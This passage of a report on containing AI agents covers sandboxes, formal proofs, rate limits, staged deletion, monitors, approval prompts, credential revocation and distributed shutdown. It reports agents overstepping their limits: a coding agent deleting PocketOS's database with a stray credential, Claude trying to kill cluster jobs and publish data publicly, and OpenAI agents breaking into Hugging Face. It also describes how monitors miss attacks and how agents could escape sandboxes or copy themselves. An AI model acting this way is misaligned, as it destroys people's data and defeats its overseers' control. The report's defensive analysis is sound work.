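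OpenClaw, the most popular of the four, was especially exposed when Eykholt and colleagues examined it in February 2026. Its main session ran outside any sandbox by default and could change the program's own code and settings. In theory, an attacker could therefore have planted an instruction for the agent to switch off its own protections.

Claude Code's sandbox stops commands from changing certain files, even in folders where they can otherwise write. These files include Claude Code's settings and the scripts that run when a user opens a command window. Without this rule, a command confined to the sandbox could leave instructions for a program that later runs outside it. CrowdStrike's version goes further by preventing both the agent and its harness from widening the limits once the kernel has applied them to the agent's process. If the settings fail to load, the program stops instead of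 running without limits.

The safest place for a control isn't always the most useful one. Anthropic put its second proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine because its servers couldn't tell a Cowork request from any other customer's request. But an agent that gained full control of the virtual machine could presumably interfere with that proxy. Anthropic says two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms sit outside the virtual machine's kernel and would survive such a takeover.

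The limits must also be in place before the agent's software processes anything untrusted. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three vulnerabilities in Claude Code caused by limits that took effect too late. In the simplest case, a programmer downloaded someone else's project to review it, and Claude Code read the project's settings before asking whether the programmer trusted the folder. Those settings could include a command to run at startup. Anthropic fixed all three by making the software wait for the programmer's answer.

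### Containment verification

Engineers normally check a boundary by trying to get through it. The next attempt might succeed even if many have failed, particularly if the agent is cleverer than the tester. Moon and Varshney tried to prove mathematically that the software around a model would never let a forbidden action through, whatever the model did.

One proof, checked with software called Dafny, starts from a fixed list of the kinds of action a model can request, such as reading a file or calling a tool. It allows the model to return any action on the list, with any details, in any order. The proof assumes nothing about the model's training, intelligence or intentions, so it applies equally to an aligned model and a hostile one.

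The safety policy is a condition on each step, written Π(s, a, e, s′). Here s is the state of the system before the step, a is the action the model requests, e is the outside effect that follows, and s′ is the state afterwards. When the software rejects a request, e is "no effect". The theorem is that Π(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) holds at every step i for every possible sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on.

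The proof uses a simple and a detailed description of the software. Dafny first checks that the simple version obeys the policy for every sequence of actions. It then checks that the two versions start in matching states, and that every step the detailed version can take matches a step of the simple one and leaves the two in matching states. By induction, every run of the detailed version mirrors a run of the simple version. Finally, Dafny checks that a detailed step obeys the policy whenever the matching simple step does, so the detailed version also obeys the policy.

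Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, a deliberately small program for building agents, using an interface with four kinds of action. They proved that the software lets an agent read files only inside its workspace, call only approved tools and take no more than a set number of steps. They believe this is the first such proof for any agent framework.

The two researchers identify several gaps in the guarantee. The biggest comes from an assumption they call effect exclusivity, which is that everything the agent does to the outside world must go through the verified software. If the agent can reach the network some other way, or exploit a flaw in the operating system, the theorem doesn't apply. The proof also starts from actions in the correct format, so a separate, unverified component must turn the model's text into such actions. Finally, the guarantee relies on Dafny to check the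 proof and to translate the verified code into the Python program that runs.

A proof can also establish the wrong thing. If the policy had said that Cowork may send data to Anthropic's address, a verified proxy would have enforced the policy and the attacker would still have received the files. Moon and Varshney ran into a related problem when they used Claude models to write the formal descriptions. In one setup, the model left a field empty because the field didn't fit the agent. The safety condition on that field was then true only because there was nothing to check. The proof still passed, as did three tests meant to catch bad specifications.

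Finally, the strength of the guarantee depends on how narrow the list of actions is. If one of the actions is "run any shell command", the software can prove only that the command went through the approved channel, and only the sandbox limits what the command does. Most coding agents have that action because it is what makes them useful. The method seems best suited to agents with a narrow job, and nobody has yet shown that it works for a program with dozens of kinds of action.

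### What tight limits cost

Some of the limits described above made agents more useful, although limits also restricted what agents could do to some extent. After Anthropic added the sandbox to Claude Code, users saw 84% fewer permission prompts, because a command that can't do much harm needs less supervision. Moving credentials and generated code away from the rest of Anthropic's hosted service made it faster as well as safer. A session no longer had to wait for a container that it might never use, and the typical delay before Claude's first response fell by roughly 60%.

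Virtual machines can be fast. Anthropic cites a lightweight type called Firecracker that can start in under an eighth of a second. In the first version of Cowork, the agent itself ran inside a virtual machine, so if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and Claude couldn't help the user fix it. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and left inside only the code that the agent runs. It says this had little effect on security, since the virtual machine still restricts that code. It also moved some add-on tools out, partly because they needed to reach databases and other programs on the user's computer. The remaining isolation prevents companies' own security software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine.

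The more serious problem may be that people bypass limits that get in their way. Docker, a common tool for running containers, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. Most programs that use databases can't connect to them from inside it, even at an approved address, because they don't use the proxy. Anthropic's documentation suggests running such commands outside the sandbox, where they have all of the user's access. It also warns that if an exempted command runs a script from the project folder, Claude can rewrite the script and then run it without restrictions. A single exemption may therefore remove most of the sandbox's protection.

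Matching an agent's limits to its job avoids some of this. An agent that writes reports from a customer database needs to read the database but not change it, and Anthropic notes that companies can deploy a read-only agent far more widely than one that can write to live systems. But a limit on reach can't protect a database from an agent whose job is to edit it.

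## Limits on how much an agent can do, and how fast

A customer-service agent that issues refunds needs access to the company's money, but the company can cap how many refunds the agent issues, how fast it issues them, or how much it pays out. Fraudulent refunds still go through until the agent reaches the cap, but the company knows the most it can lose.

### The token bucket

The simplest cap is a counter that resets, such as one that allows 600 refunds each hour. But an agent can issue 600 refunds in the last minute of one hour and 600 more in the first minute of the next.

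The token bucket, a method from computer networking, can limit how fast an agent acts. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a textbook chapter, describes an imaginary bucket that fills with tokens at a steady rate and loses any overflow. Sending a packet of data uses up a token. For agents, "permit" is a clearer word, because "token" can also mean some credentials or a short piece of text that a model processes. An agent's bucket holds at most b permits and gains r permits a minute, and each action uses one. When the bucket is empty, the software delays or refuses further actions. Stored permits allow short bursts of work, which a rule of one action every six seconds would slow down.

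The bucket also sets a firm maximum. Suppose it starts full. After T minutes it has gained at most rT permits, and the agent can't have spent more than the original b plus those, so

number of actions ≤ b + rT.

If each action uses one permit and loses at most L dollars, an agent that starts with b permits and gains r more per minute can lose at most L(b + rT) dollars in T minutes. With 20 permits, a refill of 10 a minute and refunds of up to $50, the agent can issue at most 20 + 10 × 30 = 320 refunds in half an hour, which cost at most $16,000. This limit holds whether the losses are caused by a bug, a dishonest customer or an attacker who controls the agent.

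Over a full day, though, the same bucket allows 14,420 refunds, or $721,000. The textbook's remedy is a second bucket with a larger store and a slower refill, and every packet must satisfy both. The first bucket then limits bursts, and the second limits the long-run total.

The calculation assumes that L is tolerable and that there is only one set of buckets. Either assumption can fail.

### The PocketOS deletion

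PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage their bookings. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database that PocketOS's customers relied on, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* by the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6.

The agent had been doing a routine task in a test environment when a credential didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, using a credential it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that credential to manage web domains, without realising that it could also delete volumes. A single request, which took nine seconds, deleted the database and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume. Railway's API didn't require confirmation.

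The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing data from payment records, calendars and emails.

A token bucket would not have prevented this deletion, because even a bucket with one permit allows one deletion. A spending cap would not have either, since the request cost almost nothing. Crane complains that Railway had no rate limit or cooldown on destructive operations. A limit on repeated deletions could only have protected a second database, but a delay before the first deletion took effect would have helped.

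### Delays and staged deletion

Staged deletion provides that waiting period. The system marks data for deletion at once but erases it later, and the owner can cancel in between. Railway already held deletions made through its website for 48 hours, but its API erased volumes immediately. A Railway employee explained the difference in *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about another customer's loss on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident.

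Railway eventually recovered all of PocketOS's data, according to Abdelwahab in Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway also extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and to the backups. It did so because an agent, unlike a person, doesn't hesitate before a bad command, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026).

The delay reduces L in the bound. If somebody notices an unwanted deletion within two days, it causes some hours of downtime instead of the loss of the whole database. The delay is passive, but it only gives time for a response.

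The agent must also be unable to skip the delay. If the same credential can empty the queue of pending deletions, the agent can still delete data immediately by making two requests instead of one. The restore function has to work too. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a Railway customer describes reconnecting a volume that was awaiting deletion in July 2026 and still being unable to open its files. Delays can also cause confusion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon reported that deletions were failing and kept repeating the command because the volumes still appeared in a list. An agent reading that list could easily make the same mistake.

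A company can delay other irreversible actions too. It can hold outgoing emails for ten minutes or pay refunds in a batch at the end of the day. For data theft, the delay has to come before the data leaves, because nobody can recall it afterwards.

### One allowance for the whole group

If a company runs forty refund agents and gives each its own bucket, they can issue 40 × 320 = 12,800 refunds in half an hour, costing $640,000, without any agent exceeding its limit. The textbook gives the general rule that N senders with separate buckets are together limited only as if they shared one bucket N times as large that refills N times as fast. All forty agents must draw on the same bucket to hold the total at 320.

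This matters more for agents than for employees, because an agent can often start others to help it. Cloudflare's *Spend limits* documentation describes a setting for AI spending that creates a separate budget for each value of a label, such as an agent's ID. Each new agent with a new ID then gets a new budget, so the company also needs a limit on total spending.

Agents that share a budget can overspend it even if each one checks the balance first. Suppose $10 remains and two agents check at the same moment. Each sees enough for an $8 purchase, and together they spend $16. A lock can prevent this by making each agent wait while another checks and updates the balance. In tests reported in *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), groups of agents exceeded a shared budget in all 30 runs without a lock and in none of 30 with one. Khan also collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets,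 from public reports between 2023 and 2026. The cases come from many software projects, but they can't show how common overruns are.

A lock is harder to maintain when the agents run in several data centres. *Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting* (Raghavan, Vishwanath and colleagues, 2007) describes limiters at separate sites that cooperate to enforce one overall limit. Cloudflare instead accepts some error. It waits until a request finishes to record how much of the limit it used, so a burst of simultaneous requests can briefly exceed the limit.

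A shared bucket limits only agents whose actions pass through it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) warns, citing Anthropic research from October 2026, that models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. The company's cap would not limit a copy running on somebody else's computer, unless the copy still needed the company's credentials to do harm.

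### The virus throttle

The clearest older experiment with a rate cap on harmful software involved computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. A worm contacts as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can. In his 2002 paper *Throttling Viruses*, Matthew Williamson of Hewlett-Packard's research laboratory observed that an uninfected computer contacts new machines slowly and keeps returning to the same few. He proposed limiting only the connections to new machines.

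Twycross and Williamson built the limiter and described it in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (2003). It kept a list of up to five recently contacted addresses and let connections to them through at once. When the list was full, a request for any other address joined a queue, and the throttle released the request at the front once a second. A busy computer could therefore reach about one new machine a second. Because the throttle delayed requests instead of rejecting them, a legitimate program slowed by mistake usually had only a short wait.

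They also added a cut-off that blocked all new connections once the queue reached 100 requests. This was an active safeguard, because it treated a long queue as a sign of infection. Nimda, a real worm that tried well over a hundred connections a second, triggered the cut-off in a quarter of a second, after making one connection. A test worm that tried 20 connections a second triggered it in about five seconds, after making five.

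Twycross and Williamson then released Nimda on an isolated network of 16 computers, repeating each test ten times. Without throttles, the worm infected all 16 in just over 20 minutes on average. Throttles on a quarter or half of the machines made little difference. With throttles on three-quarters, the worm reached only about half the machines in the same time and still hadn't reached them all after 70 minutes. With throttles on every machine, it didn't spread at all. Throttles had to be widely used to help because they stopped a computer from passing on the worm but not from catching it.

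These tests included the throttle's cut-off, so they don't show what the cap would have achieved alone. It would at least have slowed Nimda more than a hundredfold. But a worm that tried one new machine a second would never have built up a queue, and it could have contacted 86,400 machines in a day.

The throttle appeared to interfere little with normal use. Colleagues who installed it reported no slowdown, and when the developers replayed recorded company traffic through a simulator, most of it passed without delay and none of it looked like a worm. These were preliminary results from the throttle's own inventors. Wong, Bielski and colleagues (2005), in *Empirical Analysis of Rate Limiting Mechanisms*, later compared several limiters on real traffic and recorded attacks. They found substantially fewer errors in those based on DNS, the directory that programs use to look up internet addresses.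 A worm that guesses addresses at random does not need to look them up.

Windows XP allowed only ten unfinished connection attempts at a time to slow worms, but this also hampered file-sharing and video programs, according to Philip's *Windows Vista tcpip.sys connection limit patch for Event ID 4226* (2008). As the title suggests, users were looking for ways to remove the limit. Microsoft had turned it off by default by the second service pack for Windows Vista, according to the company's *How to enable the half-open TCP connections limit* (2009).

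The throttle worked because worms and office computers behave very differently. Harmful and normal behavior may be harder to tell apart in agents, since a research agent that opens hundreds of unfamiliar websites could be doing what its user asked.

### What to count

The virus throttle counted new connections because a worm needs them to spread. Other harms call for other counts.

| Cap on | Useful against | Still permits |
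|---|---|---|
| Actions | Repeated harm of a known size, such as bad refunds | One catastrophic action |
| Money | Runaway bills and large payments | Harmful actions that cost little |
| Computing time | Endless loops and long attacks, such as password guessing | Harm that takes seconds |
| Data sent | Theft of large collections of files | Theft of a password, which is only a few characters |
| Copies launched | Agents that multiply their allowance by starting others | Anything one agent can do alone |

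Each cap leaves some of an agent's behavior unrestricted, so developers tend to combine them. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) tests limits of 10, 15 or 30 tool calls a session alongside spending limits of 5, 10 or 50 cents. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) proposes budgets for tool calls, text, time and the risk of a harmful change. Software can enforce a budget for calls or time by counting, but a risk budget is a form of active containment because it relies on somebody's estimate of how dangerous an action is.

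Even a simple count can measure the wrong thing. *The Agent That Retried Its Way Past Your Rate Limit* (tianpan.co, 2026) gives the example of a customer's click that leads to thirty model calls, where a limiter that counts clicks records only one event. Spending caps can fail in another way, because the software that counts spending is often separate from the software that carries out actions. *The Budget Cap That Fires After the Action Already Shipped* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that a cap may stop the spending only after the agent has done the damage.

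How well a budget limits spending also depends on when the software checks it. The limit in *Persistent Billable State* stops later calls but not the one that crosses it, so spending can exceed the limit by up to the cost of one call, or of several if they run at once. Before each call, the system in *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) works out the most text the call could use, sets that amount aside from the budget, and returns the unused part afterwards. This keeps spending within the budget if the estimate really is a maximum. Khan found that a cautious estimator set aside four to six times the actual cost, which can tie up a lot of money. The method can also fail for models that reason at length before answering, because providers charge for hidden text that the output limit doesn't cover.

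### Setting a limit from normal use

A limit should be high enough for almost all legitimate work and not much higher. Designers usually find that level by recording what the agent does when nothing is wrong, as Williamson did with network connections. Chen and colleagues set the allowance for each part of a task from attack-free runs. A retry doesn't renew the allowance, because otherwise an attacker could plant error messages that keep the agent retrying forever. Interrupted work can draw on a separate reserve that is shared by all parts of the task and never refills.

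Spending limits based on past runs differ greatly between kinds of work. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports what OpenAI's Codex cost to run on several sets of test tasks. On 300 programming tasks, each tried at three effort settings, the costliest run cost $4.16. On 80 tasks using a computer's command line, the costliest run cost $12.66, and a $5 cap would have interrupted one or two tasks at each setting. On 200 tasks from a third set, no run cost more than 71 cents. A single cap of $13 would have allowed all this work to finish, but it would also have let a hijacked agent on the third set spend 18 times as much as the costliest normal run.

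Suppose the refund agent's records show at most 12 refunds in any half hour. The original bucket allows 320, so an attacker could add 308 fraudulent ones, worth up to $15,400, without exceeding the limit. A bucket that holds 12 permits and gains one every two minutes would have let through every refund on record without delay. It allows at most 12 + 0.5 × 30 = 27 refunds in half an hour, which reduces the maximum loss from $16,000 to $1,350.

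Future activity may not resemble the records. A product recall could bring in hundreds of honest claims in a morning, and the tighter bucket would delay most of them. If this happens often, somebody will raise the limit or switch it off, as Windows users did. As a precaution, a new cap can first run for a few weeks in a mode that only logs what it would have blocked. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends slowing an agent gradually as it nears its budget, so that it doesn't stop too early. It also recommends separate budgets for each reasoning cycle, task and day.

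The daily budget limits the damage from an attacker who knows the bucket's refill rate and stays just below it. Even the tighter bucket allows 732 refunds in 24 hours, worth $36,600. If the agent's busiest day on record had 150 refunds, a daily limit of 150 would reduce the total to $7,500.

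## Interventions that wait for a detection

A daily cap of 150 refunds limits a company's loss from a hijacked refund agent to $7,500, but it treats honest and fraudulent refunds alike. A monitor that recognised the first fraudulent refund could limit the loss to $50. Active safeguards can be that precise if several steps succeed in sequence and quickly enough.

### The chain from event to stop

For an intervention of this kind to work, a harmful event first has to leave a trace that a detector can observe. The detector has to flag the event, and a person or program has to decide to act. The order to stop then has to reach the software that can carry it out, and the agent has to stop, along with any copies or helpers it has started.

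Each link has a probability p, the chance that it works if all the earlier links have worked, and a duration t. The probabilities multiply and the durations add:

chance of a stop = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

time until the stop = t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄ + t₅

Here is a hypothetical example for a monitor that alerts staff.

| Link | Chance that it works | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| The event leaves a visible trace | 95% | 1 |
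| The detector flags it and alerts someone | 83% | 30 |
| Someone decides to stop the agent | 90% | 30 |
| The order arrives | 99% | 1 |
| The agent and its copies stop | 95% | 10 |
| Whole chain | 67% | 72 |

The chain in this example fails about a third of the time, although no single link fails more than 17% of the time. Even a perfect detector would raise the chance of a stop only to 80%. The total time, 72 minutes, is the T in the token bucket formula. In that time, the refund agent's first bucket would allow 740 refunds, or $37,000.

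Anthropic warns that when a planted instruction leads an agent to send data out through an approved service, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. A detector that reads the log afterwards has nothing to find, so it doesn't trigger an intervention.

The decision to stop an agent can fail because nobody has settled in advance what justifies a stop. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks for when losing control of an AI should trigger an emergency response.

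In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. Under a rule OpenAI set afterwards, described in its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI's technical report also sets a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, so the two steps could take an hour even when everyone meets the targets. The company is also building a system that ends a test run if nobody responds to an alert.

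### Blocking a command before it runs

Some harms take far less than an hour. The request that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds. A classifier that checks each command before it runs avoids this problem, because the delay slows the agent's work without giving the harm time to occur.

Claude Code's automatic reviewer works this way, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. Fixed rules first let through actions that Anthropic considers low-risk, such as reading files or editing them inside the project folder. A second AI model then checks whether the user authorised each remaining action. A request to "clean up old branches", for example, doesn't authorise deleting the shared copies on a server. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's requested actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something it shouldn't.

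The reviewer works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. On its own, it missed 6.6% of the overeager actions in Anthropic's test set and blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The second stage reasons at length about whatever the first flagged. It cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. In May 2026, Anthropic repeated the 0.4% figure and reported the 17% miss rate as a catch rate of roughly 83%.

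The false-alarm rate is better established than the miss rate. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its employees, but it measured misses on only 52 real overeager actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

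Miss rates also depend heavily on the test. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports two later tests. In the first, the reviewer judged dangerous commands that researchers had inserted into coding sessions. In the second, the safety company Apollo Research built attacks to find the reviewer's weaknesses. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test that used server-maintenance tasks, with instructions that varied in how specific they were.

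| Test cases | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands slipped into coding sessions | 11% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after improvements to the reviewer | 7% |
| 142 unsafe actions in the outside test | 81% |

The last figure is second-hand, and an AI model did much of the labelling. Part of the explanation is that the earlier rules let 93 of the test's 253 actions through without review by the model. Among the 160 it reviewed, the model still missed 70% of the unsafe ones. A company therefore can't assume a published catch rate will hold for its own agents.

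False alarms do little harm in this design because the agent receives a reason with each refusal and usually finds another way to do the job. If every false alarm ended the session instead, about 87% of sessions with 500 harmless actions would end early. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in total, the software stops the agent and refers the matter to the user, or ends the program if no user is present.

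### Why most alarms are false

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose that agents at a company take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and that a detector has the May 2026 rates. It catches 83 of the harmful actions, but it also flags 0.4% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 4,000. Only 83 of its roughly 4,083 alarms, or about 2%, are real.

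In general, if h is the share of actions that are harmful, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = ch ÷ (ch + f(1 − h)).

Catching every harmful action would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 2.0% to 2.4%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall almost fiftyfold, to about 0.008%. The share also depends on how common harmful actions are where the detector is used. If one action in a hundred were harmful, as might happen during an attack, 68% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

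Suppose each alarm goes to an employee who needs five minutes to check it. Checking all the alarms takes about 340 hours, more than eight working weeks, and finds one real case for every 48 false ones. An employee who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 98% of the time. Employees learn that alarms are usually false and check the next one less carefully, which lowers the probability of the third link even if the detector stays the same. Alarms that staff raised or received but didn't act on also contributed to the 2026 incidents.

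A company can send people fewer alarms by reserving them for the most severe cases, as OpenAI does. Hugging Face made a similar change after the July break-in, and a severe signal now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). But a stricter threshold usually misses more harm, so a company has to weigh those misses against the risk of wearing out the people who review the alarms.

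Running the same detector again may not help much. Anthropic ran a sabotage monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, the monitor caught eight attacks every time and missed 20 every time. If each run had had an independent 50% chance of catching an attack, an attack would have escaped all ten runs only about once in a thousand. The monitor evidently had consistent blind spots, which repeated runs don't remove.

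### Human approval

Approval prompts rely on a person to detect dangerous commands. Claude Code users approved about 93% of prompts in May 2026 and 97% by August. Those rates don't show how often people catch a dangerous command, so Anthropic ran an experiment to measure that.

Researchers hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed the same.

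The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own files at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want a good result for its reviewer. Still, the gap is very large, and the decline over a session fits what Anthropic had already seen among its customers.

The experiment also shows that a tired second checker adds little. Of the 116 dangerous commands that the reviewer allowed, people refused six. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, but people would have had to answer a prompt for every command.

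Many users had already stopped answering some or all prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks, and nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that approve some commands in advance. In August 2026, Anthropic began making the reviewer the default, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says it has since become the built-in starting mode on every plan.

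People do better with fewer, larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Experienced users approve individual steps automatically about twice as often as beginners, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and concedes that switching to the reviewer is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action.

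### Revoking credentials

Once someone has decided to stop an agent, they can revoke its credentials. Services then refuse its requests, whether or not the agent cooperates. Axios describes a product from MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, that blocks the credentials for a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. In the scheme Blycha and colleagues propose, revoking one authorisation also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those the agent has passed to its helpers.

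Revoking an agent's authorization can still leave its work running. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that has put a job in a remote queue and made a reservation with an outside provider. The operator cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit, but a remote worker can still run the queued job and turn the reservation into a purchase.

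Their remedy first retires the old authorisation in a central record, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each service then installs a "fence" at the point where it would carry out an action, and refuses anything that still relies on the retired authorisation. In their tests, a scheduled action still went through after cancellation alone and after a change to the central record alone, but adding the fence stopped it. These were small tests of their own software, with no outside providers.

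The stop also has to spare legitimate work. A remote worker may be serving two customers when the first withdraws permission. Shutting the worker down would harm the second customer, but leaving it running might let the first customer's job continue. In Zhu and Wang's design, the worker can continue only with tasks that the second customer's permission covers by itself.

Confirmation is another weak point. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) gives an example in which two receivers confirm and save a revocation order, but one can't pass it on to the systems it controls. An operator who counted confirmations would wrongly conclude that the fourth link had worked. Zhu and Wang's software therefore reports one of three results: the old authorisation can no longer cause anything, it still can, or the answer is unknown. The software never counts a missing reply as success.

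### Shutting down an agent on many machines

Axios points out that advanced AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull in an emergency. The model may run in one data centre and the harness in another, while programs the agent started run somewhere else.

Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, explains why stopping the agent may not stop its work. The agent may have delegated a task to another agent, scheduled an action for the next day, launched a program that runs independently, or saved instructions that other agents will read later. Stopping it could even trigger a task, if a program is configured to start one when the agent's regular signal ceases.

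Lu proposes that the system keep a record, before any emergency, of all the work each agent starts or delegates. The agents can't alter this record. When a stop is needed, a controller uses the record to cancel tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. Before stopping an agent, the controller disables any task set to run if that agent stops responding. A separate program then checks for processes still running and access still open. If the record is incomplete, the operator may have to stop unrelated work to be sure of stopping everything the agent started or delegated.

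The number of copies matters because one copy that keeps running may be enough to continue the harm. Suppose each of 50 copies has a 99% chance of stopping when ordered, and that the failures are independent. The chance that all 50 stop is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If each copy has a 99.9% chance of stopping, the chance that all 50 stop rises to about 95%.

An operator can also stop agents by category. OpenAI is developing tools that halt test runs across the company by type of agent, workload or task, so responders don't have to find each run individually. According to Blycha and colleagues, NVIDIA says its Sentry hardware design can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary. NVIDIA's figure is for one machine and an attempt that the monitor has noticed.

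Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, considers much more extreme cases, in which an AI system works against its operators across several countries. Stopping it might mean shutting down networks or power supplies, and the incident would still resume if dormant copies survived on other devices and restarted when the power came back. He therefore treats removing the threat as a separate step that must come before anyone lifts the emergency measures. For accidents involving many interacting systems, which may develop faster than people can make decisions, he favours automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on stock exchanges.

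### Rollback

Rollback means using a saved copy to restore a system to an earlier state after something has gone wrong. Saving the copies is passive, since the software does it whether or not there are signs of trouble, but restoring from one is active because somebody has to notice the damage and decide to do it.

Rollback gives the earlier steps more time. They must finish while the copies survive, which may be days or weeks, instead of before the harm is complete. Anthropic's reviewer can let the agent edit project files unchecked partly because programmers use version control, which keeps earlier versions, to review and reverse the edits.

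Restoring a backup late also erases legitimate work. If a company restores Monday's database on Thursday, it removes the damage but loses three days of genuine bookings, and the three-month-old backup that PocketOS first restored left a much larger gap. A backup can also contain the cause of the problem. If a planted instruction was already in the agent's saved notes when the software made the backup, restoring that backup brings the instruction back. Lu recommends reviewing any such saved material before a restart.

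Nothing can make data secret again after it has left. Lu notes that a shutdown also can't necessarily undo changes to another organisation's systems. The same is true of rollback, because a company can restore only what it controls.

### How fast a response must be

*Internet Quarantine*, a 2003 study by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, calculated how quickly defenders must respond to self-spreading computer worms. It simulated outbreaks modelled on Code-Red, which infected almost 360,000 computers in fourteen hours in July 2001. The study defined reaction time as the time needed to detect the worm, inform every participant and activate the defence.

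Each infected computer in the model tries r random internet addresses a second. There are 2³² possible addresses, and N of them belong to vulnerable computers, so early in the outbreak an infected computer finds new victims at a rate of

β = rN ÷ 2³² per second.

For Code-Red, r was 10 and N was 360,000. This gives about 0.00084 a second, or one new victim every 20 minutes.

Blacklisting blocks each infected computer after somebody has identified it. If this takes less than 20 minutes, the average infected computer is blocked before it infects another, and the outbreak dies out. In the simulations, blacklisting with any reaction time under 20 minutes kept the worm to 1% of vulnerable computers over 24 hours, but infections rose steeply when the reaction time was longer.

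The other defence, content filtering, recognises the worm's own code, so a single detection is enough to block every copy. This gave defenders two hours to react. For a faster worm making 100 attempts a second, keeping infections to 10% required a reaction within 3 minutes for blacklisting and 18 minutes for filtering. At 1,000 attempts a second, even filtering had to begin within about 2 minutes. During Code-Red, human administrators couldn't routinely respond in less than a day, so Moore and colleagues concluded that the response would have to be automatic.

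Those results assume that every computer takes part. In a more realistic version, only the 100 largest networks filtered traffic, covering 99.7% of the paths between networks. A worm making 100 attempts a second still reached at least 18% of vulnerable computers, even if the filters reacted in under a second, because it kept spreading along the unfiltered 0.3% of paths.

These simulations model simple programs that choose their targets at random, so the figures in minutes don't apply to AI agents, but the difference between the two defences probably does. Halting agents one at a time resembles blacklisting, and gives each agent time to start others before it is halted. Halting every agent of the same type resembles filtering, which is a good reason to build the kind of tool OpenAI is developing.

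### What active safeguards add

Despite these weaknesses, active safeguards can do things that a fixed limit can't, such as take account of context. Anthropic describes a case in which an engineer asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The reviewer blocked the action because the role didn't match the request. An agent that sets up access for people needs to assign roles, so a fixed rule against assigning them would have kept it from doing its job.

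They can also stop harm done through permitted routes. In another session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. It had the access to do so. In a third session, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. A list of approved sites might have prevented that, but a programmer whose job is to publish code needs that site on the list. These are a company's own examples of its product working, so they show what such a reviewer can do, but not how often it does it.

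Active safeguards can also reveal that a barrier has failed. A company cannot tell that its network boundary has a hole until somebody examines the traffic. OpenAI learned that its agents had got past their barriers in July 2026 only after a security alert about unusual use of credentials. By then, Hugging Face's security team and its own agents had detected and stopped the activity on their side.

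## How reliable sprinklers and fire alarms have proved

Most published catch rates for agent monitors come from tests, and none is more than a few years old. Sprinklers have a much longer record in real use. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), an American organisation that writes fire safety standards, has published figures on them since 1897.

### How a sprinkler works

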